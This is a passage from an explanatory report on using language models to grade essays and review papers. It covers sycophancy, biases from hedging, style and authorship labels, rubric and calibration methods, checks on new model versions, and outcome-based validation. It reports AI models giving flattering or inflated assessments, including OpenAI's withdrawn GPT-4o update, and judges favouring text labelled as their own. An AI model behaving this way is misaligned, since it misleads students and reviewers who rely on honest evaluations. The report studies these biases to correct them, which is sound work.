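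Anthropic's stated aims leave little room for inflated scores. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for its models, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It rules out white lies, "empty validation" of speculative ideas, and misleading through selective emphasis. A review that listed only an essay's real strengths could therefore break the rules if it left the student thinking a weak essay was good. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and how to phrase it kindly.

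OpenAI describes its aims in the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In a version from early 2025, OpenAI asked models to give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question, which is close to what the experiments in this section test. It also asked them to behave like "a firm sounding board", according to The Decoder.

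A few weeks later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's responses became "overly supportive but disingenuous". *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, an anonymous retelling of the company's account, adds that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of a product, and had no dedicated pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. The episode shows that stating an aim in writing does not guarantee that a model will meet it, and that users' immediate reactions are a poor check on flattery.

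Users don't always prefer flattery, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI responses. The preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Simply training models to agree less could therefore remove deserved praise as well as undeserved praise.

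Both companies' aims are hard to measure. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to the company's summary, quoted by Willison (2026), one criterion was whether praise was "proportional to the merit of ideas", and 9% of the conversations included sycophantic behaviour. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 5.5 (its system card) defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. But judging whether praise for an essay is excessive requires knowing how good the essay is. Without a rubric or expert scores, a classifier can recognise gushing language but will probably miss an undeserved 4 given in a calm tone.

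### Confident and cautious wording

An author's writing style can also change a score when the content stays the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the 504 conference papers in their study, once in confident language and once in cautious language. The cautious versions used more hedges, such as "appears" and "tends to". Six models then reviewed each version separately. The last two columns of the table show how often a model rated only one of the two versions above the acceptance threshold.

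| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

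All six models favoured the confident versions. Qwen3 VL and Gemma 3 rarely changed a decision because they rated almost every paper well above the threshold. Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference, at about seven to one, even though its scores were the closest to the human reviewers'. Good agreement with experts therefore doesn't rule out this kind of bias.

The comparison exaggerates the differences an author would normally encounter, because the cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the original papers had 1.5. Hedging can also change meaning, since "this may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "this improves accuracy". The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve every claim, and automated checks suggested that it mostly did, though the cautious versions did slightly worse. In the more realistic comparison with the originals, all six models scored the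 cautious versions lower, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. Heavy hedging therefore seems to lower a paper's scores more than sounding surer raises them.

The same study found no clear preference between wording typical of native and non-native English writers. To check that the test could have detected a preference, the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, and strong preferences for the native versions appeared. However, both versions were grammatical, publishable English, so the result doesn't show how models treat a student's grammatical errors.

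*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of adding errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to student responses while keeping the content equally correct. All three lowered the essay scores from both models, a Llama and a Qwen. Informal language lowered them the most, by an average of 1.90 points out of 10 with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, even though the prompt told the models not to let style bias them.

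Whether that penalty is a fault depends on the rubric. Slang shouldn't affect the score if a history teacher's rubric covers only the argument and the evidence. If the rubric also has a criterion for formal style, slang should lower the score somewhat, but only on that criterion. Researchers therefore have to decide what the score is supposed to measure before they can call a change irrelevant.

### Gains from automated rewriting

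Baumann and colleagues tested what happens when an AI model rewrites a whole paper without a person checking the changes or adding any experiments. They used 60 conference papers and 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and AI reviewers. On average, the rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, which is about as much as scores ordinarily vary between repeated reviews. One author might not notice the increase, but across many papers near the acceptance threshold it would change some decisions.

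Rewriting may have made the papers better, and reviewers can reasonably reward clearer writing. Baumann and colleagues argue that the edits were mostly stylistic, and that the more substantial ones were mainly new interpretations that the experiments did not support. If so, the AI reviewers sometimes rewarded changes that made a paper less accurate. But an analysis of the edits can't separate the gain from clearer prose from the gain from unsupported claims. Human reviewers who compared the two versions blind could help to do so.

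It is also unclear which stylistic edits raised the scores. The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words, such as "robust", but also more hedges, and hedges lowered scores in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. The papers also became more alike. If many authors rewrite their papers this way, reviewers will see less variety, and an author whose unusual style suits the subject may be at a disadvantage.

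### AI-written text and authorship labels

Both models that did the rewriting were from the GPT family, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than the Claude reviewer did. This fits a suspicion that AI models favour text like their own. *LLM-REVal* (2025) provides similar evidence, since its AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. But those papers differed in content as well as style, so the AI-written ones could have deserved some of the advantage.

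*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study at Durham University, found the opposite. Human markers gave human-written essays an average of 66.2 and AI-written essays 66.4, but AI markers scored the AI-written essays lower in almost every condition. Students and teachers therefore can't assume that running an essay through a chatbot will raise the score an AI marker gives it.

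Labels allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the stated author without changing the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) told models that identical material was either their own or another model's. Scores averaged about 4.9 when the material was labeled as the model's own and 4.5 when it was labeled as another model's, and the real author made almost no difference. Other labels matter much less. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) attributed short statements to a person or to an AI model, and the models' agreement with the statements changed by less than 1% compared with no label. Mistral agreed slightly less when either label was present, and OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more.

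Even a filename can act as a label. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed only the document's name, and some bias remained, though its direction was ambiguous. Nobody can reliably correct for a bias whose direction changes with the model and the label, so it is easier to leave the label out.

### Context that should affect the reply

Some of what a user says about the work is relevant to the reply. A chatbot can explain what a thesis statement is if the user says the writer is a beginner, or start with the essay's structure if the user says it is a first draft. The experiments therefore don't show that every change in a reply is a fault.

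An essay that fits the rubric's description of a 3 remains a 3 whether the writer is twelve or forty, a novice or a published author. Context may affect the tone, the order of the comments and the amount of explanation, but not the level. The warmer replies in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* suggest that this separation is practical, since their tone changed while almost all the verdicts stayed the same.

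Context can also determine which standard applies. A twelve-year-old's essay might earn a 5 on a rubric for her school year and a 2 on a university's. Both scores can be right, provided that the reply identifies the rubric. A 5 would mislead her if it came from an undisclosed switch to an easier rubric.

A score meant to describe an essay should depend only on the essay. Taking the author into account might reduce a model's average error, because professional writers usually write better essays than beginners, but it would do so by marking down exceptional beginners and marking up careless professionals. That might be acceptable when the goal is to predict how an examiner who can see the names will score.

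### Removing the cues

The simplest fix is to leave authorship and opinions out of the request. The student can start a new chat, remove her name from the text and the filename, and ask how the essay fits the rubric without mentioning that it is hers. The evidence on labels supports this, although the model may still respond as if the person asking is the author. Cheng and colleagues tested rewriting requests in the third person among other fixes for social sycophancy, and their overall results were mixed.

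Questions usually elicit less sycophancy than statements. Dubois and colleagues found that asking a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. But no question is perfectly neutral. In Parikh's experiment, models answered yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% of the time when the same question listed both names, and 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?" A student comparing two drafts should therefore use exactly the same wording for both.

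Another approach, tested in *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), is to tell the model to work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in all six models tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. Plain instructions to avoid sycophancy helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. For an essay, the equivalent would be asking the model how it would score the essay if the author had called it weak. This is a reasonable extension, but the experiments did not involve scoring essays.

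The student can go further with a blind comparison, putting her essay among several others and asking the model to compare them without saying which is hers. This prevents the model from favouring her essay because she hopes it is good. The order of the essays can also influence the model, so she should repeat the comparison with the order changed. The resulting ranking gives her a level only if the other essays already have reliable scores. Confident wording can also still influence the model, since blinding doesn't change the essay's style.

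Many users tell the model to be harsh, which usually makes its feedback less positive. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how positive two models were when critiquing poems, arguments and maths solutions. Average positivity was between 42 and 55 with ordinary requests and control prompts, and between 21 and 35 with anti-sycophancy prompts. With one model, one anti-sycophancy prompt roughly halved positivity about arguments but left it unchanged for poems. A less positive critique isn't necessarily more accurate, since some of the work may have deserved the praise.

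Suppose a panel would give the student's essay a 3.6. The model also gives it a 3.6 when she says a classmate wrote it, but a 4.1 when she says it's her own. If an instruction to be harsh takes a point off every score, the scores become 2.6 and 3.1. Claiming the essay as her own still adds half a point, and both scores are now too low. The student can't learn how harsh the model should be by asking it again, because she would need essays whose scores she already knows.

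## Experiments in calibration: rubrics, examples and human-scored samples

The number of scored essays a user needs depends on the remedy. Improving the rubric requires none, putting examples in the prompt requires a handful, and calculating a numerical correction requires an anchor sample of between ten and a few hundred essays. A student working alone can usually change only the rubric and the wording of the request, while a school with marked essays from earlier years can also try examples and a numerical correction.

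### When a more detailed rubric helps

Xiong and colleagues had a language model score 1,500 responses by students in grades 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The model got the rubric alone, the rubric with scored examples, or the rubric with an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers then repeated all three with added guidance on what the score was meant to measure and which features of a response counted as evidence for it. The table gives the range of QWK across the three grades.

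| Prompt | Without fuller guidance | With fuller guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 0.63–0.64 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Rubric and scored examples | 0.69–0.71 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Rubric and step-by-step reasoning | 0.50–0.55 | 0.62–0.67 |

The guidance helped in every case. Without it, step-by-step reasoning made the scores worse, and the model gave a 2 to about 59% of the responses, while the human raters gave a 2 to 20%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning is less useful when the model has no clear standard to reason towards.

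Extra detail doesn't always help, though. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments with different results. On essays by English learners, Yoshida found that more informative rubrics raised QWK for three of four models, but only by amounts that chance could explain, and the fourth model did worse. Frohn and colleagues found that more information made scores more reliable, but their study used short answers that were either right or wrong. Extra detail probably helps most when it makes clear what earns marks, which is easier to do for a maths answer than for "a generally well-developed response".

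Baumartz and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment, with 523 combinations of model and prompt and 631 German responses to economics and medicine questions. Some prompts listed all the criteria at once, and others covered one at a time. Some added statistics about the text or a transcript of the meeting that trained the human raters. The researchers replaced one human rater at a time with a model and checked whether agreement within the group held up. It held up with at least one combination for 91 of the 103 criteria, but in only 14.6% of all the replacements. Prompts with the training transcript did well in economics, while prompts that covered one criterion at a time worked better in medicine.

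With about 50 combinations for most tasks and several raters to replace, some replacements will succeed by luck. A school that tries many prompts and keeps the best one should therefore test it again on essays that were not used to choose it.

### Checklists, quotations and separate requests

Another option is to replace broad levels with yes/no questions, such as "Does each main claim have a source?" *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on ASAP 2.0 essays using four models from 2024. A checklist raised QWK from 0.20 to 0.32 for the smallest model, made almost no difference for the two GPT models, and lowered it from 0.48 to 0.38 for the larger Llama. Scoring one trait at a time raised QWK for all four models, by 0.01 to 0.23. However, that method also rescales the final scores, so some of the gain may come from the rescaling.

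People can apply even a yes/no criterion so differently that a model can't reliably match their ratings. For one criterion in the German study, human raters judged whether a response about energy saving reached a clear conclusion. They were unanimous on only 29% of the responses, and their agreement was barely better than chance.

One solution is to drop the items that raters can't apply consistently. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for checklists that grade AI-written answers, keeping the items on which several AI judges usually agreed. Agreement with human labels (kappa) rose from 0.604 to 0.743. But the items that cause disagreement, such as whether an argument is convincing, may matter most, so someone should read the rejected items before deleting them.

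Hong and colleagues also built RULERS, a system that requires the model to give evidence for its scores. It first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, which it uses for every essay. The model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites the supporting passages, and a program checks the citations against the text. When the researchers removed the evidence requirement, QWK on ASAP 2.0 fell from 0.708 to 0.683. The lower figure has a standard error of 0.041, so the drop could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that citing passages makes scores more accurate, though it does let a teacher see what a score is based on.

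Better evidence supports settling the rubric's wording before measuring anything. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning and ranked the models from most lenient to most severe under both versions. Agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.89 for the Portuguese instructions but only 0.56 for the English ones. A correction that a school works out with one wording may therefore be wrong for another.

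When a model scores essays on several criteria, such as argument and grammar, sending a separate request for each criterion may help. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper models on 125 Brazilian essays. The median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. This is only indirect evidence of better scores, because a model that scored each criterion at random would have no halo.

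In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three models apply rubrics both one criterion at a time and all at once. Scoring each criterion in a separate request cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as scoring the whole rubric in one request.

### Scored examples and comparisons with known essays

A scored example shows the model what a rubric word like "somewhat" means in practice. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, adding scored examples to the plain rubric raised QWK by 0.06 to 0.07. With the fuller guidance, QWK rose by 0.12 to 0.18. The larger gain may come partly from better examples, because the guidance also included principles for choosing them. A teacher who picks example essays arbitrarily should expect a gain closer to the smaller one.

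The examples should include essays near the boundaries between levels, where the rubric's wording helps least. Any essay included in the prompt can't be used to check the model afterwards, because the model has already been given the essay's score.

A model can compare essays without using a scoring scale. Shibata and Miyamura asked five models to pick the better essay in each of many pairs. They used the answers to score every essay, then rescaled the scores to fit the rubric's range. On two essay collections, this usually worked better than other ways of prompting.

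However, stretching the results to fit the range doesn't tie them to the rubric. A weak class's best essay can still get close to the top score. Comparing the new essay with essays whose levels are known solves this problem. Suppose a student has three exemplars from the exam board at each of levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. She asks a model to compare her essay with each one twice, swapping the order the second time. Her essay wins all six comparisons with the 2s, five of the six with the 3s, three with the 4s and none with the 5s. It is about as good as the 4s, so 4 is a reasonable estimate of its level.

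This takes 24 requests, and the result is only as good as the exemplars. If the board's exemplars for a score of 4 are all long and her work is short, a model that favours length will place her work too low.

### Four ways to correct a score

A school with an anchor sample can also correct a model's scores afterwards. Suppose the model's scores on the anchor essays average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, while the panel's average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The model gives a new essay a 4.

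A constant offset adds the difference between the averages, so the essay gets 4.2. This corrects severity but leaves the model's scores too close together.

A linear correction also changes the spread. Matching the panel's spread means multiplying the essay's distance from the model's average by 1.0/0.6, which gives a corrected score of 3.2 + 1.67 × 1.0, or about 4.9. Some of that distance is error, so a smaller multiplier minimizes the average squared error. It equals the panel's spread divided by the model's, times the correlation between their scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the corrected score is about 4.0.

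Equipercentile mapping matches scores by percentile rank and doesn't assume a linear relationship between the model's scores and the panel's. If a 4 is at the 95th percentile of the model's scores, an essay the model scored 4 gets whatever score is at the 95th percentile of the panel's, perhaps a 5.

Learned cut-points suit a scale of whole numbers. A program gives each essay a continuous score, such as the average from several models, then uses the anchor essays to find the score at which each level should begin.

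All four depend on how the school combines its human scores. In ELLIPSE, the collection of essays by English learners, almost half of the averaged human scores fall exactly between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one model, Perplexity's Decider, looked 0.46 levels too severe when they rounded these scores up, 0.23 too severe when they left them unrounded, and almost exactly right when they rounded them down. A school should therefore keep the unrounded averages, or its offset will partly reflect how it rounded the scores.

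### What the corrections achieved on Brazilian essays

Sunkavalli tried three of these corrections on the Brazilian practice essays, using 100 anchor essays at a time and testing the result on 400 others. The table gives the root mean squared error on the scale from 0 to 1,000, averaged over 12 models. The last two columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper models, with a pass mark of 600. They show the share of all essays that failed on the model's score but passed on the human score, and the reverse.

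| Correction | Error (points) | Wrongful fails | Wrongful passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Constant offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The offset cut wrong decisions from 57% of essays to 26%, but the model then often passed failing essays, which it had almost never done before. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to make pass or fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

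The corrected scores still have a large error, only a little smaller than if every essay had been given the average human score. That would produce an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. Some of the remaining error may come from inconsistency in the human scores.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile mapping to overfitting, which means that the correction picked up accidents of the anchor sample. The numbers suggest a simpler cause. The models' scores have an average correlation of about 0.52 with the human scores. If a correction gives the model the same average and spread as the humans, the expected error is

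σ × √(2(1 − r))

where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and r is the correlation. With 180 and 0.52, that comes to about 176, very close to the 178 in the table. The straight line that minimises squared error should give σ × √(1 − r²), or about 154, which is what the linear correction achieved. A larger anchor sample would therefore do little for equipercentile mapping here.

Choosing between them involves a trade-off. The line with the smallest error pulls scores towards the average, so few essays get a very high or very low score. Equipercentile mapping produces the right number of high and low scores but often gives them to the wrong essays. A weak correlation makes this trade-off worse, and no correction of this kind can improve the correlation much.

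Small anchor samples are enough for an offset. With 10, 30 and 100 essays, the average error was 167, 162 and 160 points. This is close to what theory predicts:

error with n anchor essays ≈ s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here, s is the error that would remain if the school knew the offset exactly, about 159 points. On average, ten essays bring most of the improvement. But an offset based on ten essays could easily be 50 points out, which would shift every student's score in the same direction. With 100 essays, the typical error in the offset falls to about 16 points.

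### A 610-word essay

Rangel and Davalos used cut-points on the ASAP 2.0 essays. They averaged the scores of the three best open-weight models and combined the result with the essay's length. In one run with 100 anchor essays, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

and the cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. An essay starts at level 1 and rises one level for each cut-point it passes.

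All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. Its value of s was 3.68, which passes three cut-points, so the corrected score was 4. This was closer to the human score of 5 but still one point too low.

The table shows QWK on essays outside the anchor sample, averaged over 40 random splits. For comparison, two human raters reach 0.745 on this exam.

| Method | 25 anchor essays | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
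| Best single model, uncorrected | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best single model, with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Three models, with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Length alone, with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three models and length, with cut-points | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

The uncorrected model improved slightly with more anchor essays because the researchers used those essays to choose the best model. With fewer than 400 anchor essays, cut-points made a single model worse. A model that gives only whole numbers leaves few places to put a boundary, so the program has to raise every 4 or leave every 4 unchanged.

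The full method also used the ends of the scale much more. With 100 anchor essays, it gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that humans had scored that high, compared with 9% for the best uncorrected model. The share of essays with errors of two or more points fell from about 7% to 3%.

Much of this gain comes from essay length, which is a serious objection to the method. With 100 anchor essays, QWK rises from 0.575 to 0.621 when the formula leaves out length and to 0.758 when it includes it. Writers can also exploit the formula. If the models kept giving the 610-word essay a 3, its final score would be 3 at under about 510 words and 5 at over about 815, so the student could gain a level by adding some 200 words of padding. Making an essay 50% longer raises its final score about as much as a one-point increase from all three models.

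Length may partly reflect better-developed arguments, and the models add information beyond length (0.758 against 0.688 for length alone). But the relationship was measured on students who didn't know that length would count. Rangel and Davalos recommend against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions. They suggest reporting how well length performs alone, as a check on what the models contribute.

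Calibration can also work well without an explicit word count. RULERS reached a QWK of 0.708 on ASAP 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini and 200 anchor essays, and 0.702 with 100. Its correction combines several trait scores with measures of the model's uncertainty. When Hong and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to a single overall score from the same model, QWK was only 0.541. This may be partly because several trait scores give the correction more information. Length may still affect scores indirectly, because a longer essay contains more passages that can satisfy the checklist.

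The newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, may need less correction, but Rangel and Davalos calibrated only the open-weight models.

Anchor samples need enough essays at the ends of the scale. Only 1% of the ASAP 2.0 essays in this study had a human score of 6. A random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a random sample of 25 has about a 78% chance. Without any, the program would have little basis for deciding where level 6 begins.

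A correction can sometimes carry over to a new essay question on the same exam. When Rangel and Davalos worked out the correction on six questions and tested it on the seventh, QWK averaged 0.74. The exception was a question about car-free cities, which had the longest essays. The correction lowered QWK on that question from 0.70 to 0.63 because the link between length and score was different. Carrying a correction to a different exam is riskier. Sunkavalli found that the models' severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 human standard deviations between the Brazilian and American essays.

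### Twenty essays to check a new version

A new version of a model can make an old correction wrong. A school can easily detect this by having the old and new versions score the same fixed set of essays and calculating the average change in score. Because the essays are the same, differences in their quality don't affect the result. Detecting the change doesn't require human scores, but correcting the new scores to the human scale does.

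Sunkavalli tested this on the five version changes in the study, averaging three scores per essay from each version. With 20 essays, the check detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time and gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. The fifth change, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by only 19 points out of 1,000, and detecting it reliably took about 100 essays.

The change in score had a standard deviation across essays of between 47 and 104 points, depending on which two versions were compared. With 20 essays, the average change is therefore uncertain by about 11 to 23 points. A fall of 133 points is obvious, but a fall of 19 is hard to tell from chance.

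Monitoring QWK was less efficient. For the 133-point fall between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, a QWK check detected the change 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50. It also requires human scores and doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell.

### Correcting an average without correcting anyone's score

In a simulation of that 133-point fall, calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays removed almost all of it. The average difference between the versions fell to −0.1 points and was within 13 points of zero in 95% of cases. A school could therefore compare this year's average with last year's even though the model had changed.

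Individual scores remain far less certain than averages over hundreds of students, where most of the errors cancel out. The error is still about 154 points after the linear correction, so a student with a corrected score of 600 could plausibly have a human score from about 300 to 900.

Statisticians have a method for estimating averages this way, called prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap model scores with a few human ones:

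corrected average = average model score on all essays + average of (human score − model score) on the human-scored essays

Suppose a school district has 1,000 essays, and the models' scores average 3.2. Teachers score 100 of the essays, chosen at random, and find that the models' scores on those are 0.4 too low on average. The corrected average is 3.2 + 0.4, or 3.6.

Adding 0.4 to every score corrects the average, but individual scores can still be wrong. Among the 100 essays, the models may have scored one 1.4 points too low and another 0.6 too high. After the adjustment, the first is still a point too low and the second is a point too high. The district can report an average of 3.6, but it can't tell any of the other 900 students that their own score is right.

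The method also shows how much the model scores improve the estimate. Suppose the gaps between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the human scores alone have a standard deviation of 1.0. The corrected average then has a standard error of about 0.8/√100, or 0.08. The 100 human scores alone would give 0.10, and reaching 0.08 without the model scores would take about 156 human-scored essays, so the teachers are saved from marking about 56. If the gaps varied more than the human scores, using the model scores would make the estimate less precise.

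The 100 essays have to be a random sample. If teachers choose the essays that look most difficult, the 0.4 correction will apply to difficult essays rather than to the district as a whole. A single correction also may not suit every group. If the models score too close to the middle of the scale, adding 0.4 to every score will leave a strong school's average too low and a weak school's too high. Comparing the schools fairly requires human scores from each.

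### Why other models can't replace the anchor sample

Human scoring is expensive, and the consensus of several models could replace it as the standard if the models' errors were independent. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* by comparing ratings from five models and three people on 1,182 AI-written answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

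| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, models agreed with each other about as well as people did with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which concerns requirements that a rater can verify.

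These correlations allow a rough estimate of how closely a very large panel of similar models could match human ratings. For linguistic acceptability, the panel's average rating would correlate with one person's ratings at about 0.207/√0.356, or 0.35, roughly the same as a single additional human rater (0.357). It would correlate at only about 0.58 with the consensus of many people, and adding more models wouldn't raise that figure. For task quality, the corresponding estimate is 0.83.

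Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in all seven of their datasets that use graded scales, including the ELLIPSE essays. On ELLIPSE, four models had an average QWK of 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the human scores. Humans put 36% of their ratings at the top two levels, while none of these models put more than 4.2% there, so a school that relied on the models' consensus would identify far fewer strong writers than human raters would.

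The Decider did much better on those essays. When asked one way, it matched the human score 51.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the human raters, and the researchers can't explain why. It also agreed less with the three ordinary language models than the competing model did, so a vote among the models would have counted against the most accurate one.

Agreement between models could still help a school without human scores rule out a poor model. Among the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested, those that agreed most with the other models also tended to agree most with humans, with a correlation of 0.93. But all 18 compressed the scale, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed that the best essays were scoring too low.

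### A procedure for a school

A student without an anchor sample can use a fixed rubric and published exemplars, but she can't measure how far the model's scores are from the examiners'.

1. Write a rubric that states what counts as evidence for each criterion. Have two teachers try it separately on ten essays and rewrite the items on which they disagree. Then fix the wording, the model and its settings, because changing any of them can change the severity.

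2. Collect at least 30 essays on the same kind of assignment, and preferably 100 or more. Have two trained people score each one separately, and keep the unrounded average. Choose the essays at random, then add some very strong and very weak ones. Leave the added essays out when estimating an average.

3. Put about a third of the essays aside for a final test.

4. Use the rest to compare a few prompts, with and without scored examples. If students will see a separate score for each criterion, send a separate request for each. Don't measure the errors on essays that appear in the prompt.

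5. Compare the human and model scores at each level. If the gap is about the same everywhere, add a constant. If it changes steadily, use a linear correction. Cut-points are worth trying with 100 or more essays and a score finer than whole numbers. Leave out word count if the score has consequences for the writer.

6. Test the chosen method on the essays from step 3. Look at the typical error for one essay, the average error at each level, and the wrongful passes and fails at any pass mark. If a typical error could change a student's result, have a teacher mark the essays near the pass mark, as well as those with very high or very low AI scores.

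7. To report a class or district average, use the random part of the anchor sample to correct it, and give the margin of error. Don't present the result as a correction to each student's score.

8. Keep 20 of the essays for checking new versions, or about 100 if a small change would matter. Score them again on a regular schedule and whenever the provider announces an update. If the average moves by more than chance would explain, stop using the old correction and repeat steps 5 and 6 with the new version.

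## Later outcomes as the standard

Anyone can count a paper's citations, even when reviewers disagree about its originality. Citations, patents and project results don't depend on one reviewer's taste, and they show what happened after a committee accepted the paper or a maintainer merged the code. They seem the obvious standard for answering someone who asks a chatbot "will this succeed?"

Outcomes can take years to arrive. A research grant can take five years to produce its papers, which then need several more to collect citations, but an applicant choosing between two drafts needs an answer this month. The model that made the prediction will probably be obsolete by the time the result is known.

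Luck also affects outcomes. Two teams may solve the same problem in the same month, and the better-known team may get most of the credit. Many outcomes are never observed, because a funder that rejects a proposal usually doesn't find out what the project would have produced.

A decision can cause the outcome it seems to predict. A grant pays for the people who write the papers, so funded projects would publish more than rejected ones even if the funder had chosen at random. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared biomedical articles that at least three experts had recommended on a website with articles from the same journal issues that no expert had recommended. The experts' choices tracked citations more closely than any model's did, but some of those citations may have come from scientists who read an article because experts had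 recommended it.

The best model in that study was GPT-4o-mini trained on the experts' choices. Its verdicts had a rank-biserial correlation of 0.634 with citations adjusted for field and year. In a random pair of one article it recommended and one it didn't, the recommended article has the higher adjusted citation count about 82% of the time.

### How selection hides a real relationship

Seeing outcomes only for accepted work makes reviewers look worse at predicting success than they are. Suppose review scores and later success have a correlation of 0.50 across all applications. A score one standard deviation higher then predicts success half a standard deviation higher, and scores account for 25% of the variance in success.

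Now suppose the funder accepts only the best applications, which halves the spread of the scores. An extra point of score still predicts half a point of success, but the scores now account for a variance of only 0.0625, while everything else still contributes 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.25/√0.8125, or about 0.28. In general,

correlation among accepted work = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation across all the work and u is the spread of scores among accepted work divided by the spread among all of it. Statisticians call this range restriction. It doesn't take extreme selection. If the scores follow a bell curve, accepting the top quarter is enough to halve their spread.

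The formula assumes that the funder selects by score, that the relationship is a straight line and that other influences vary equally at every score. The first assumption often fails. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, found that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded some applications with slightly worse scores, which were not typical of others with the same scores. The NIH also negotiated changes with applicants in response to the reviews, so the project that was scored could differ from the one the scientists carried out.

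### What grant reviewers can predict

An NIH percentile score ranks an application against others that the same committee reviewed, and lower is better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes an analysis of about 130,000 funded grants. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The analysis controlled for the applicants' past records, so the committees seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

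Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, the scores explained less than 1% of the variance in citations, and their AUC for identifying grants with above-median citations was 0.54, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

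The two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues' own trend line falls by 9.6 citations per percentile point, so grants scored 5 should average about 96 more citations than grants scored 15. That is a large difference, because half of the grants had fewer than 128 citations. But citations vary so much among grants with the same score that the score is a poor predictor of any one grant's citations.

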